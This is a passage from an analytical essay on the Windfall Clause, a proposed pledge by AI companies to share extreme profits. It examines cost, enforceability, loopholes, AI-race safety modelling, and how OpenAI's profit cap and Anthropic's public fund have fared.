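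However, the company's prospects improve as the cost of the pledge rises. In every cell of the table, the pledge takes just under 10% of the windfall profits the company can expect. Suppose investors value a start-up at $100 billion only because they see a small chance that it will earn $5 trillion a year. Signing would cost its shareholders nearly $10 billion, even though the windfall is very unlikely. The pledge is cheap for an established company whose value comes mainly from other business, but not for a company whose value depends on the windfall.

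### What a company gains, and whether its directors may sign

O'Keefe and colleagues expect a company that signs to gain goodwill from customers, an advantage in hiring and some protection from hostile governments. In one study they cite, firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. A single pledge would surely have a much smaller effect, but a small effect might be enough. A company with a $5 billion payroll that could pay its staff 2% less would save $100 million a year, nearly as much as the yearly equivalent of the pledge. The savings would also begin soon after signing, decades before any payment was due.

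The political benefit is harder to estimate. A government might hesitate to seize a company that had promised to share its profits with the world, since other countries would lose their share. But this argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that a company with windfall profits could defeat a tax, because such a company would have little reason to fear one. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and reply that nobody can predict whether the company or the government would win. Since the fight would be expensive for both sides, a pledge that prevented it could leave both better off.

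Companies sometimes offer money after a windfall because they fear a backlash. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare worth somewhere between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor declined because accepting would have drawn attention to the size of the profits. Even if the governor had accepted, the company would have chosen the amount, which a formula agreed in advance would have prevented.

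Directors also need to be legally free to sign. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must act in the corporation's interests. Delaware courts usually defer to directors' business judgement and allow charitable gifts that might benefit the company, but the gifts must be reasonable in size. For guidance, the courts look to the federal tax code, which lets companies deduct donations of up to 10% of taxable income. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the main case on the question, the courts approved a settlement that included gifts to a museum. The parties' estimates of the gifts' value ranged from 7% to 17% of the company's income.

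A payment under the clause could exceed those percentages. A company whose profits equalled 5% of world product would owe about 16% of those profits, and one in the top band would owe more. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts should judge the decision by its expected cost on the day the directors signed, as they do with stock options. In 2005 Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg options that later brought in more than $5.3 billion before tax. The options were worth far less when the board granted them, and $5.3 billion would have been absurd pay from a company valued at $100 million earlier that year.

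If courts accept this reasoning, directors have only a limited time to sign. Once a windfall is imminent, the expected cost is enormous, and agreeing to the clause could breach their duty to shareholders. No court has ruled on a contract like this, and it is also unclear whether anyone could make the company pay decades later.

### What a cheap promise tells outsiders

O'Keefe and colleagues describe signing as a "convincing, costly signal" that a company means to develop AI ethically. This is hard to reconcile with their argument that signing costs very little. Outsiders can use a signal to recognise sincere companies only if it costs insincere ones more to send. But a company can sign almost for free if it never expects a windfall or if it expects to escape the contract.

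Signing the clause might suggest that a company has poor prospects. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that directors who put shareholders first should be less willing to sign when a windfall looks likely, so signing is evidence that the company does not expect one soon. If employees and customers reason the same way, they will give the company little credit for signing, and it will lose much of the benefit that was supposed to persuade it to sign.

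A company could make its promise more convincing by paying something now. The low 1% band does this to some extent, but only for companies that are already extremely profitable. O'Keefe and colleagues also discuss a fund that would buy shares in AI companies and pay dividends to the public. The fund would affect companies immediately, so they would get used to it before the stakes were high. But obligations that take effect sooner cost more, so companies would be less willing to accept them.

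The weakness of the signal matters more to the company than to the public. Someone may give away half a lottery ticket because they think it is worthless, but the recipient still gets half the prize if it wins. Likewise, a binding pledge could be valuable to the public even if it gave no evidence of the company's character.

The public may also value distant payments more than shareholders do. If it discounts the future at 2% a year instead of 10%, the same 1% chance of $488.12 billion a year is worth about $110 billion today, around a hundred times what it costs the company. This comparison overstates the clause's advantage, because a charity that could invest at 10% would do just as well on average with $1.08 billion in cash. Unlike the cash, though, the pledge provides insurance, because it pays out when AI has made one company immensely rich and many other people may have lost their livelihoods.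 O'Keefe and colleagues compare this to "unemployability insurance" for workers whom AI has replaced.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Signing early might produce fairer terms even if it were no cheaper. Companies that do not know which of them will succeed have less reason to press for terms that favour the winner. This reasoning resembles the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the idea that people would choose fair rules for society if they did not know what position they would hold in it. O'Keefe and colleagues also think people will negotiate better in calm conditions than after some have become much richer and others resentful.

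Suppose five companies compete for a $100 billion prize, each with a 20% chance of winning. If each pledges to give up 20% of the prize if it wins, its expected payment is $4 billion. None gains by haggling over which companies should pay more, because they are all in the same position.

But companies usually have some idea of who is ahead. If one of the five has a 60% chance and the others have 10% each, the leader expects to give up $12 billion and each of the others only $2 billion. The leader has the strongest reason to refuse, and its signature is the most valuable to the public. If only the other four signed, the public could expect $8 billion instead of $20 billion, and would most likely receive nothing.

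One variant of the clause would set a lower rate for companies that are more likely to earn a windfall. To bring the leader's expected cost down to $2 billion, its rate would have to fall from 20% to about 3.3%. That might persuade it to sign, but if it won, the public would receive $3.3 billion instead of $20 billion. This trade-off can be avoided only while companies don't know who will win, and that uncertainty has already diminished because a few companies now train the most capable models. Those few may still be unsure which of them will win, but many other companies already know that they won't.

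Signing could also make a company less likely to win. Investors might prefer a competitor that had promised nothing, because they would keep more of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a signatory could pay in shares instead of cash, and give new investors a class of share with first claim on the profits. New investors would then lose little to the pledge. But they would be paid before the distributor, which might receive much less than the formula specified if the company issued many such shares.

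The people who draft an early agreement may find it easier to be impartial about who receives the money. They do not know which countries will host the winning companies or which workers will lose their jobs, so they have some reason to cover everyone. That reason is weaker in countries that already host the leading developers.

### Experiments on promising before winning

People may also find it psychologically easier to promise money they do not yet have. In standard economic theory, the timing of a request should make no difference. Someone who would give £2 out of a £10 prize should be as willing to promise it before the draw as to hand it over afterwards.

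Kellner, Reinstein and Riener (2018), in *Ex-ante Commitments to "Give if you Win" Exceed Donations After a Win*, tested this in five experiments with 1,363 participants in Britain and Germany. The participants, mostly students, completed a task or survey for a chance to win a small prize, such as a £10 voucher. The researchers asked some of them before the draw to commit part of the prize to charity if they won, and others only after they had won. Across the five experiments combined, people asked beforehand were 23% more likely to give and committed 25% more, an average of about 17% of the prize compared with 14% for those asked after winning.

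The effect was in the same direction in all five experiments, but only three of the differences in the amount given were statistically significant on their own, one of them only by a lenient standard. The clearest result came from an online experiment with non-student adults, in which 60% of those asked beforehand agreed to give, compared with 40% of those asked afterwards. The average share given was 19% when people were asked beforehand and 10% when they were asked afterwards.

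Kellner and colleagues consider two main explanations. The first is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. People who have already won may feel that the money is theirs, so giving some away hurts. The second is that a promise to give only if they win lets people look generous, to themselves or to others, at a lower expected cost. If so, people should promise more when they are less likely to win. In the online experiment, however, people with a 10% chance of winning did not promise more than those with a 50% chance, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference. There is little evidence, then, that making a windfall less likely makes people more generous with it.

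The Windfall Clause would also delay payment. For *Give More Tomorrow* (Breman 2006), a telemarketing company called 1,134 regular donors to Diakonia, a Swedish development charity, and asked them to increase their monthly donations. It asked a randomly chosen half to start with the next payment and the rest to start two months later. The average increase was 18.6 kronor a month in the first group and 24.6 kronor in the second, 32% more. Most of the difference came from larger increases among the donors who agreed to give more. The share who agreed was 34% with the delay and 31% without it, a difference that could have been due to chance.

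A year later, 96.6% of the donors were still giving, and cancellation rates in the two groups were almost the same. *Give more tomorrow* (Breman, 2011) added a second trial comparing an immediate increase with delays of one and two months. Donors again agreed to larger increases on average when the payments started later, and the effect lasted.

A promise to pay later can also be easier to break. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2016), in *Time-Inconsistent Charitable Giving*, found that about 30% of people agreed to give $5 to charity immediately, and that giving rose by half when the payment was a week away. But Kellner and colleagues report that in one version of that research, nearly half of the students who had pledged backed out when they could reconsider a week later.

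How people pay may explain much of the difference. Diakonia took the money automatically, and donors who changed their minds had to contact the charity or their bank. In the online experiment by Kellner and colleagues, payment was also automatic unless winners revised their decision. None of the 30 winners who had pledged reduced their donation, and four increased it. But in another of the five experiments, winners had to make the donation themselves, and only 12 of 20 did. The groups were small and the experiments differed in other ways, but the results suggest that a company would be more likely to keep a pledge if payments continued until it stopped them than if it had to decide each year to make them.

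The experiments studied donors, and companies may behave differently. A board has lawyers and financial models, and shareholders can object if it gives away money because the money does not feel real yet. The stakes were also tiny, and the delays lasted weeks or months, not decades. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that people make companies' decisions and may have the same biases, but none of these experiments tested whether those biases affect what a company promises.

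Two real cases show that founders and companies will promise part of an uncertain fortune. Through the Founders Pledge, entrepreneurs make a legally binding promise to donate part of what they receive if they sell their companies. Kellner and colleagues cite figures showing that by March 2018 it had recorded 1,200 pledges worth $419 million and 31 donations worth $13 million. When Google filed to sell shares to the public in 2004, it announced that it would give about 1% of its equity and profits to its foundation, and O'Keefe and colleagues report that it followed through the next year. These cases do not show how much less the same people would have promised after becoming rich, and Google's 1% was far below the clause's 20% and 50% rates.

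### Whether a shared pledge would make a race safer

A company might also sign because it wants its competitors to be more careful. Companies racing to build a powerful AI system may neglect safety to finish first, but winning matters less if the winner has to give away much of the prize. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) studied this effect in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* by adding the clause to a mathematical model of an AI race that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016.

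Each company in the model has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the company with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is also the probability that the world avoids a disaster, which would be equally bad for every company. The model also includes "enmity", a measure of how much a company minds losing. At 0, a rival's victory is as good as its own, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster. When the companies know one another's capabilities, the winner chooses:

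**Safety = lead over the second company ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1**

For example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. Under the clause, the winner donates a share τ of the prize. The companies may value those donations less than money they keep, so the model includes a second measure, "donation enmity" (d). It is 0 if a donation is as good as winning the money and 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. The clause multiplies the original enmity by (1 − τ) / (1 − τd). This reduces enmity whenever d is less than 1, because winner and loser both benefit from the donated part of the prize.

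The table applies these formulas to the same example, with a donation enmity of 0.2. A payoff of 1 means winning safely and keeping everything, and 0 means disaster.

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Winner's expected payoff | Loser's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 72% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.70 |
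| 100% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Even the winner does better with a pledge, because it gives up some of its profits but will probably survive to enjoy the rest, whereas without one it will probably lose everything in a disaster. But the pledge has to be large. Under the illustrative Windfall Clause, a company with profits equal to 2% of world product would give up about a tenth of them, which in this example raises the chance of avoiding disaster by only four percentage points. Rates that seem generous as philanthropy may therefore do little to slow a race.

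The result also depends on every competitor signing. Bova and colleagues propose a contract that takes effect only once all have signed, so that no company is bound while a rival remains free. But this lets a single company, perhaps in another country, block the whole agreement. Each company must also trust the others to pay if they win.

The companies must also value the donations enough. If donation enmity in the example were 0.8 instead of 0.2, a 50% pledge would raise the chance of avoiding disaster only to 48% and cut the winner's payoff from 0.40 to 0.29, so a company that expected to win would refuse. Letting companies help choose the causes might solve this problem, but O'Keefe and colleagues want the public to have a say in how the money is spent and want to keep powerful companies from controlling it. A company so far ahead that it can win without neglecting safety would gain nothing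 from the clause and would give up part of its prize.

Bova and colleagues find that companies can often agree more easily once they know one another's capabilities, which weakens the case for signing early. In their main example, with two companies, an early pledge of the whole prize is worth signing only if donation enmity is below about 0.4. Once capabilities are known, both companies would accept some pledge whenever enmity is below 0.5, unless the winner would already have been completely safe. By then they know how large the lead is and can choose the smallest pledge that makes the race safe, such as the 65% in the table. An early agreement can still be easier in some races, mostly those with intense enmity.

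This differs from the conclusion of O'Keefe and colleagues because the winner in the model gets a safer race in return for its pledge. The value of that safety rises with the chance of a windfall, as does the cost of the pledge, so a low chance gives early signing no advantage in the model. Bova and colleagues still recommend starting early, because persuading every competitor takes time and safety research cannot wait until the end of the race.

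They also conclude that an early pledge is credible, because companies that learn their positions during the race would usually still prefer the clause to having none. That comparison applies while the clause is still making the race safer. Once a company has won and avoided disaster, it already has that benefit, and paying can't add to it. In the example with a 65% pledge, a winner that pays ends up with 0.87, while one that breaks its promise and escapes punishment keeps 1.

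## What keeps a company to a promise once keeping it is costly

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when it is the best one to announce today but no longer the best one to carry out later. A company that breaks its pledge after winning an AI race is an example.

### Time inconsistency and commitment devices

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), the classic analysis of this problem, concerns governments. It gives the example of a flood plain where it would be best for nobody to live. The government announces that it will not build dams or levees there, but if people build houses anyway, protecting them becomes the best policy. People foresee this, so they build the houses and the government then builds the levees.

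Suppose families would gain $30 million by living on the flood plain, floods would do $100 million of damage to unprotected houses, and levees would cost $60 million. Families who expected no levees would stay away. But once the houses are there, the government can prevent $100 million of damage by spending $60 million on levees. If it does, the families gain $30 million, taxpayers lose $60 million, and the country is $30 million worse off than if nobody had built there.

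According to Kydland and Prescott, the problem in this example is that nothing makes later policymakers consider how expectations about their decisions affected what people did earlier. It arises even though the government is neither selfish nor short-sighted. A fixed rule can therefore produce better results than choosing the best policy at each moment. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can still prescribe different responses to different events, provided that policymakers specify them in advance. The Windfall Clause is a rule of this kind, since the payment depends on profits.

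A company that signs the clause is in a similar position to the government, but has a stronger temptation to break its promise. It gains from making the promise before the windfall, because employees, customers and officials may treat it better. Once the windfall arrives, the company has already had any benefit from that treatment, and breaking the promise would let it keep the money for its own shareholders.

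A commitment device reduces this temptation by making the promise costly or impossible to break. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes such tactics as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In its example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes any higher. Buying the house for $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000, more than it is worth to them, so the seller has good reason to believe that $16,000 is the final offer.

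Schelling points out that the "right" to be sued helps a corporation borrow, even though it looks like a burden, because nobody would lend to a company that could not be sued. A company that wants people to believe its profit pledge likewise has an interest in making the pledge easy to enforce. It loses that interest once the windfall arrives, so it has to make the pledge enforceable beforehand.

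### The condition for keeping a promise

A company that cares only about its own costs will keep a promise when:

**C ≤ e × D + R**

Here C is the cost of keeping the promise, e is the chance that someone successfully enforces it, and D is what the company must then pay, including the original debt. R is what the company loses when damage to its reputation drives away customers or staff, or makes governments hostile.

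A company can be willing to sign because a windfall is unlikely and the expected cost is therefore low. Those low odds give it no reason to pay once the windfall has happened and the obligation falls due. In the example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a company that signed at an expected cost of about $1 billion would then have to pay $488 billion a year.

The table shows how large the loss of reputation would have to be for the company to pay $488 billion.

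| Chance of enforcement | If the penalty is $50 billion | If the penalty is $488 billion | If the penalty is $976 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $438 billion | $0 | $0 |
| 90% | $443 billion | $49 billion | $0 |
| 50% | $463 billion | $244 billion | $0 |
| 10% | $483 billion | $439 billion | $390 billion |

If a court would only order the company to pay what it already owed, any chance of escaping enforcement makes breaking the promise attractive, unless the damage to its reputation would offset the expected saving. Making the company pay twice what it owed removes that incentive if the chance of enforcement is at least 50%. However, English courts refuse to enforce contractual penalties that are out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interests, and American courts apply a similar rule. A contract may therefore not be able to impose the penalties in the right-hand column.

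Reputation might be enough in some cases. The company in the example earns $5 trillion a year, so $244 billion is about 5% of its profits. Angry customers and governments could plausibly cost a company that much, but one this profitable may have few competitors for customers to switch to. Reputation works best when everyone can see that the company has broken its word. A company that disputes the meaning of "profit" in court will probably lose less goodwill than one that openly refuses to pay.

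A record of small payments would not prove much either. Schelling suggests building trust by dividing a large promise into small instalments, so that cheating on any one gains little and puts future dealings at risk. The clause's 1% band would have a similar effect at first. But a company that paid the $240 million due on profits like Nvidia's recent ones could still default when the bill became 2,000 times larger. If a single default ended the obligation forever, the company would save that payment and all later ones, together worth about $5.4 trillion at a discount rate of 10%.

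The condition doesn't account for managers wanting to keep their word, as some probably would. But a windfall might come decades after the company signs, when other people run it.

### The imbalance in legal resources

The parties can also draft a promise carelessly because it is unlikely to come due. In *Jan Leike on the windfall clause*, a critique written in 2020 and posted on the EA Forum in 2022, Leike, an AI safety researcher, imagines a company earning $11 trillion a year that could rationally spend up to $10 trillion to avoid one year's payment. If the drafters had a budget of $10 million, the company could spend up to a million times as much to get out of the promise.

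Leike doubts that any legal system has faced such an imbalance. In 1990 McDonald's sued two people for libel over leaflets that criticised it. The defendants spent about £30,000 over ten years, while McDonald's reportedly spent several million pounds, a ratio of less than 1,000 to 1. Leike admits that the windfall figures are invented, and $10 trillion is too high for the illustrative clause, under which a company never owes as much as half its profits. But with $488 billion at stake and a drafting budget of $10 million, the ratio would still be almost 49,000 to 1.

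A commenter replied that once a company has hired excellent lawyers and examined all the evidence, another billion dollars will not help it much. The clause's distributor would also have more to spend by then, because investors might finance a lawsuit in return for part of such a large claim. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making the company pay the distributor's legal fees and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in court. These measures could make the lawsuit fairer, but they could not close a loophole that the drafters left in the contract decades earlier.

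The public is in the best position to demand strict enforcement terms when the company signs, while a windfall still seems unlikely. A company that intends to pay loses little by accepting such terms, and even one that might not pay will expect them to cost little. If a company accepts the payment formula but resists the enforcement terms, outsiders have reason to doubt that it intends to pay.

### Contracts and who can enforce them

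A contract can make enforcement more likely, but only if it is valid and somebody is entitled to sue. English and American courts generally require *consideration*, which means each side gives something in return for the other's promise. A promised gift does not meet this requirement. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the distributor of a company's donations could meet it by taking on duties of its own, such as setting up charitable programmes and publicising the donations.

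American law also favors charities that have received only a promise. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of contract law, treats promises to donate as binding even without proof that the charity relied on them. California and New York require some action in response to the promise, but setting up a distributor would probably be enough.

Shareholders might try to stop the payments. In Delaware, they would normally have about three years from the signing to challenge the directors' decision, and the Chancery Court held in *Kahn v. Seaboard* that carrying out an old contract does not restart that period. Shareholders who objected only when the windfall arrived would therefore probably be too late. O'Keefe and colleagues also expect courts to protect an innocent distributor's contractual rights, but a distributor that is too close to the company might receive less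 protection. In the *Revlon* takeover case, a Delaware court similarly blocked a deal favouring one bidder after finding that the bidder and Revlon had used it to shut out a rival.

Somebody must also have *standing*, the legal right to bring a case. If the company owed everyone on Earth an equal share of $488 billion a year, each person would be due about $60, too little to justify a lawsuit. A single distributor with a claim to the whole amount has a much stronger incentive to sue, but someone then has to supervise the distributor. In the United States, usually only state attorneys general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its money, and they have little incentive to. O'Keefe and colleagues borrow a solution from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne, who proposed that charities give an outside "contract plaintiff" the right to monitor and sue their managers. A windfall contract could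 also let this outsider sue the company if the distributor failed to.

Even a valid contract binds the company only as long as the other party insists on it. In Schelling's house example, the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the buyer's bet. A company could similarly offer the distributor a smaller payment to give up its claim. If the distributor has an even chance of winning $488 billion, it should accept anything above $244 billion, ignoring legal costs. The company would be willing to pay that much plus whatever avoiding the reputational damage of a public fight is worth to it. If enforcement is weak, the company may therefore pay less than it promised without openly breaching the contract.

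The price could fall much further if insiders controlled both sides of the negotiation. A company may also be able to change its own rules instead of breaking a contract, as OpenAI did when it removed the cap on its investors' profits. One safeguard is to require consent from an independent body that would lose more than it gained by agreeing. Schelling imagines institutions whose success depends on a reputation for never renegotiating. A trustee that enforced pledges for many companies might have such a reputation to protect, unlike a distributor that dealt with only one.

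### Ways around the Windfall Clause

A company might not need to break the contract if it could arrange for the profits to appear somewhere else. O'Keefe and colleagues consider three ways of doing this:

- **Subsidiaries.** The company could assign its profits to a subsidiary that never signed. They would prevent this by binding the parent company and counting the profits of the whole group, wherever it earned them. American companies have postponed US tax by keeping profits abroad, because the tax was not due until they brought the money home. That would not work here, since the clause could count foreign profits as soon as the group earned them.
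- **Dividends.** The company could pay its profits to shareholders before paying the distributor. US law generally allows dividends only out of what remains after liabilities, so this would be illegal if the clause was already legally binding. If it was only a voluntary promise, there would be no liability to deduct.
- **Asset sales.** The company could sell its AI to a firm that has not signed. But the sale price would count towards its profits, so the distributor would receive a share. If shareholders keep one-third of what the AI earns, they will also keep only one-third of what the company sells it for. They therefore gain nothing unless the buyer pays more than the AI is worth to the company.

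The answer on subsidiaries is convincing for companies that remain in one group, but a company could also split into independent firms. Under the illustrative rates, a company with profits equal to 2% of world product would owe 0.209% of world product. If it split into three equal firms, each with profits of about 0.67%, all three would fall in the 1% band. Together they would owe only 0.017%, which is 92% less, even though the same shareholders could own all three. The contract would therefore need to bind every firm the company later spun off and apply the rates to their combined profits.

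The answer on asset sales depends on the company receiving a fair price in a form that counts as profit. John Bridge shows how a company might avoid this in *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an analysis of English law posted on the EA Forum. Suppose a major shareholder privately believes that one of the company's divisions has an 80% chance of soon producing a windfall. The shareholder persuades the company to sell the division to another firm for shares in that firm, which the company then distributes to its own shareholders. Those shareholders keep their stake in any future windfall, but the division's new owner never signed the clause. If outsiders think the division is worth little, the sale may not take the company's profits above the threshold.

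### The remedies problem

The distributor might sue over this sale before any windfall has appeared. English courts usually award damages, which are meant to put claimants where they would have been if the other side had kept its promise. When a loss depends on uncertain future events, judges estimate the chance of it, but they award nothing if that chance is only "remote speculation". Bridge expects many judges to be sceptical that a company is about to earn more than 1% of world product. To prove that it is, the distributor would need technical evidence that the company controls.

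For example, suppose a windfall would pay the distributor $1 trillion and its true probability is 80%. The sale then costs the distributor $800 billion on average. A judge who put the probability at 1% would award $10 billion, and one who considered the windfall speculative would award nothing. The penalty for breaking a promise can therefore be tiny even if the distributor is certain to win its case.

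The alternative to damages is *specific performance*, an order to do what the contract requires. English courts will not grant it to someone who gave nothing in return for the promise, and they may decide that damages are enough when the promise was to pay money. They also will not make a company break a contract with a buyer who acted in good faith. If the buyer did not know that the sale was meant to avoid the clause, the distributor might not be able to recover the technology. Bridge concludes that a rational company would often break the contract.

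The proposed remedies also have problems. The parties could let a panel of experts estimate the chance of a windfall, but the company would want sceptics on the panel and would know more than any of the experts. They could agree in the contract that a windfall is not "remote speculation", but a court might treat that clause as an unenforceable penalty. A promise to issue a unique class of shares might work better, because courts are more willing to order someone to hand over something money cannot replace.

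Bridge was a law student who studied only English law and abandoned the project in 2023, so the conclusion needs testing by experienced lawyers. It is also narrower than the title suggests. Bridge sees no similar difficulty in recovering overdue payments, because the court would not need to predict a windfall that had already happened. If a case over an earlier sale lasted until the windfall, the damages might also be much larger. The contract is therefore weakest just before the windfall, when the company can foresee profits that a court could not yet predict.

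### Moving the asset in advance

The distributor could hold shares in the company, or bonds that convert into shares once profits pass the threshold. It would then already own its portion of the profits and would not have to sue for it, and the company could no longer keep the money merely by refusing to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues note that directors would then owe the distributor the same duties they owe other shareholders.

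But an asset that is harder to take back usually costs more to give away. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, mostly because of its existing business. Giving the distributor 10% of its ordinary shares would cost the other shareholders about $100 billion, nearly a hundred times the expected cost of the pledge in the earlier example. Bonds that convert only after a windfall would cost much less because they give the distributor no claim on ordinary profits.

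Even if the distributor owns shares, the company could reduce their value by issuing new shares with a prior claim to the profits or by moving its most valuable technology to another firm. O'Keefe and colleagues would give the distributor shares without votes, partly to avoid legal problems, so the contract would have to give it a veto over such changes.

### Giving the decision to someone who does not profit

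A promise is also easier to keep if the person who decides whether to pay does not profit from refusing. Schelling observes that an insurance company's threat to sue is more credible than its customer's, because the company has a reputation to maintain in later cases. An AI company could similarly give trustees the power to make payments and forbid them to own its shares.

Trustees who do not profit may still lack the will to resist those who do. They may depend on the company for information or reappointment, or come to believe it would use the money better than anyone else. Their independence therefore depends on who can appoint and remove them.

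A manager with no financial stake may also gain influence by giving money away. Larks (2023) argues in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* that the clause would mainly benefit the companies' managers and concentrate power in their hands. Having an independent body distribute the money would reduce this danger, but O'Keefe and colleagues consider giving companies some say in the spending to persuade them to sign. Delaware law would provide little protection, since Delaware courts have allowed managers to direct corporate donations to their favourite charities.

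### Turning the promise into law

A government could make the pledge a legal duty and collect the money the way it collects taxes. It could also set penalties that courts would not enforce in a private contract. US copyright law similarly allows damages far above the price of a book, which helped produce Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement.

But a later legislature can repeal the law, and a company with windfall profits would have plenty of money to lobby for repeal. The government, rather than the company, would then have the time-inconsistency problem. Governments do keep some promises of this kind. Kydland and Prescott point out that once an invention exists, letting everyone copy it would be efficient, yet governments grant patents because they want people to keep inventing. Governments may have less reason to keep a promise about a windfall they expect only once.

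A new law could also weaken an existing pledge. If a tax can replace payments under the clause, a company might lobby for a small national tax to avoid a large global obligation. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an independent international body decide whether a tax is an adequate substitute.

### A checklist for judging a commitment

Outsiders can enforce a promise only if they can tell whether the company has kept it. Schelling recalls that in 1950, the US agency running the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to others. But the agency had not set base amounts, so nobody could have checked whether a country's aid had been raised or cut. The table applies this test and four others to the Windfall Clause.

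| Question | What to look for | The Windfall Clause as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Is the trigger clear? | Outsiders can tell from published figures when the obligation falls due | Mostly, if the contract specifies the accounting rules and the estimate of world product |
| Did the parties fix the amount in advance? | A formula leaves the company no discretion | Yes, but a later tax might replace the payments |
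| Can an outside party enforce it? | An independent body has standing, information and money for a lawsuit | Possibly, depending on who runs the distributor |
| Who must consent to changes? | People who would not gain from weakening the promise | Undecided |
| Has the asset already moved? | The company can no longer take back the money or shares | Not in the basic version, though the company could issue shares or convertible bonds |

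The questions about enforcement and consent matter most when the company still holds the asset. A precise trigger and formula make a lawsuit easier to win, but they help little if nobody can sue or if the company can persuade a friendly distributor to drop the case.

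## How profit-sharing promises at OpenAI and Anthropic have fared

OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised the public a share of their success, but at very different stages. OpenAI limited its investors' returns in 2019, when it had almost nothing to sell, and dropped the limit in 2025, when investors valued it at $500 billion. Anthropic says its founders pledged most of their shares when they started the company in 2021. The company itself created a fund for the public only a month before its shares began trading in November 2026.

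| Promise | Date | Who outside the company could enforce it | What it leaves to the company or its founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cap on investor returns | 2019 | The attorneys general of Delaware and California, on behalf of the nonprofit | Later caps, and changes that the nonprofit's board accepts |
| OpenAI Foundation's shares | October 2025 | The same two attorneys general | How the foundation spends the money |
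| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | October 2026 | None of the intended beneficiaries | Further contributions and all payments |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | 2021 | No known enforcer | Who receives the money, and when |
| OpenAI's proposed Public Wealth Fund | April 2026 | Nobody, unless a legislature creates it | Whether OpenAI contributes anything |

### OpenAI's cap on investor returns

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. By 2019 it wanted far more computing power than donors would pay for, so it set up a company, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money while the nonprofit kept control. OpenAI announced that its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they invested, and that the nonprofit would get everything above that. It negotiated a cap with each investor in advance and expected to set lower caps as its technology improved and the risk of failure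 fell.

Under the first cap, as TechCrunch explained at the time, someone who invested $10 million would have to receive $1 billion before the nonprofit got any of the excess. Some observers doubted that such a high limit made OpenAI very different from an ordinary start-up. OpenAI replied that the first investors were taking an unusually large risk.

Only a few investors had the 100-fold cap, including Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in July 2019, was not part of their round, according to Fortune (2019). OpenAI lowered the cap for new investors, as it had predicted. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2021 that the multiple was in "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post collecting the public evidence on the cap.

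The same post cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change that OpenAI had not publicly acknowledged. At that rate, a 100-fold cap would rise to 619-fold after ten years and 3,834-fold after twenty. It would then limit investors only if their returns grew by more than 20% a year for decades, which very few large companies have managed. If the reports were right, OpenAI had agreed to weaken the promise two years before abandoning it.

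The cap also began to matter financially at about the time OpenAI gave it up. Ignoring the effect of new shares, a stake bought when the company was worth $3 billion would have grown 100-fold by March 2025, when investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion. The cap had not reduced the first investors' returns before then, but keeping it would have cost them more as the company's value rose further.

### OpenAI's case for removing it

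OpenAI said in December 2024 that it needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors putting in such large sums wanted ordinary shares. Altman said in May 2025 that the profit cap had made sense when a single company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but not when there were many strong competitors. If several companies share the market, none earns the enormous profits the cap was meant to redirect, and a company with a cap has more trouble raising money than rivals without one.

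Investors' contracts support the claim about capital. SoftBank, which led a $40 billion investment in OpenAI in 2025, could have cut the total to $20 billion if the company had not restructured by the end of the year. But investors will always prefer shares without a cap, so a cap protects nobody if the company drops it when they object. OpenAI had also raised more than $13 billion from Microsoft under the old structure, so the cap made it harder, but not impossible, to raise the largest sums.

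On 28 October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Investors and employees received ordinary shares with no limit on their value. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. Microsoft got about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI did not publish how many shares the warrant covers.

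### What the nonprofit gained and lost

The foundation's 26% stake is worth something whatever the company earns, whereas under the cap the nonprofit was paid last and could have received nothing. In exchange, it gave up its claim to nearly everything above the caps. The individual caps were private, so the table uses two assumptions about the total that investors and employees could have received before the nonprofit was paid. It treats the company's value as cash to be shared out and ignores the warrant and any new shares.

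| Value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's part if capped claims total $250 billion | Nonprofit's part if capped claims total $400 billion | Value of a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $250 billion | $100 billion | $130 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.75 trillion | $4.6 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

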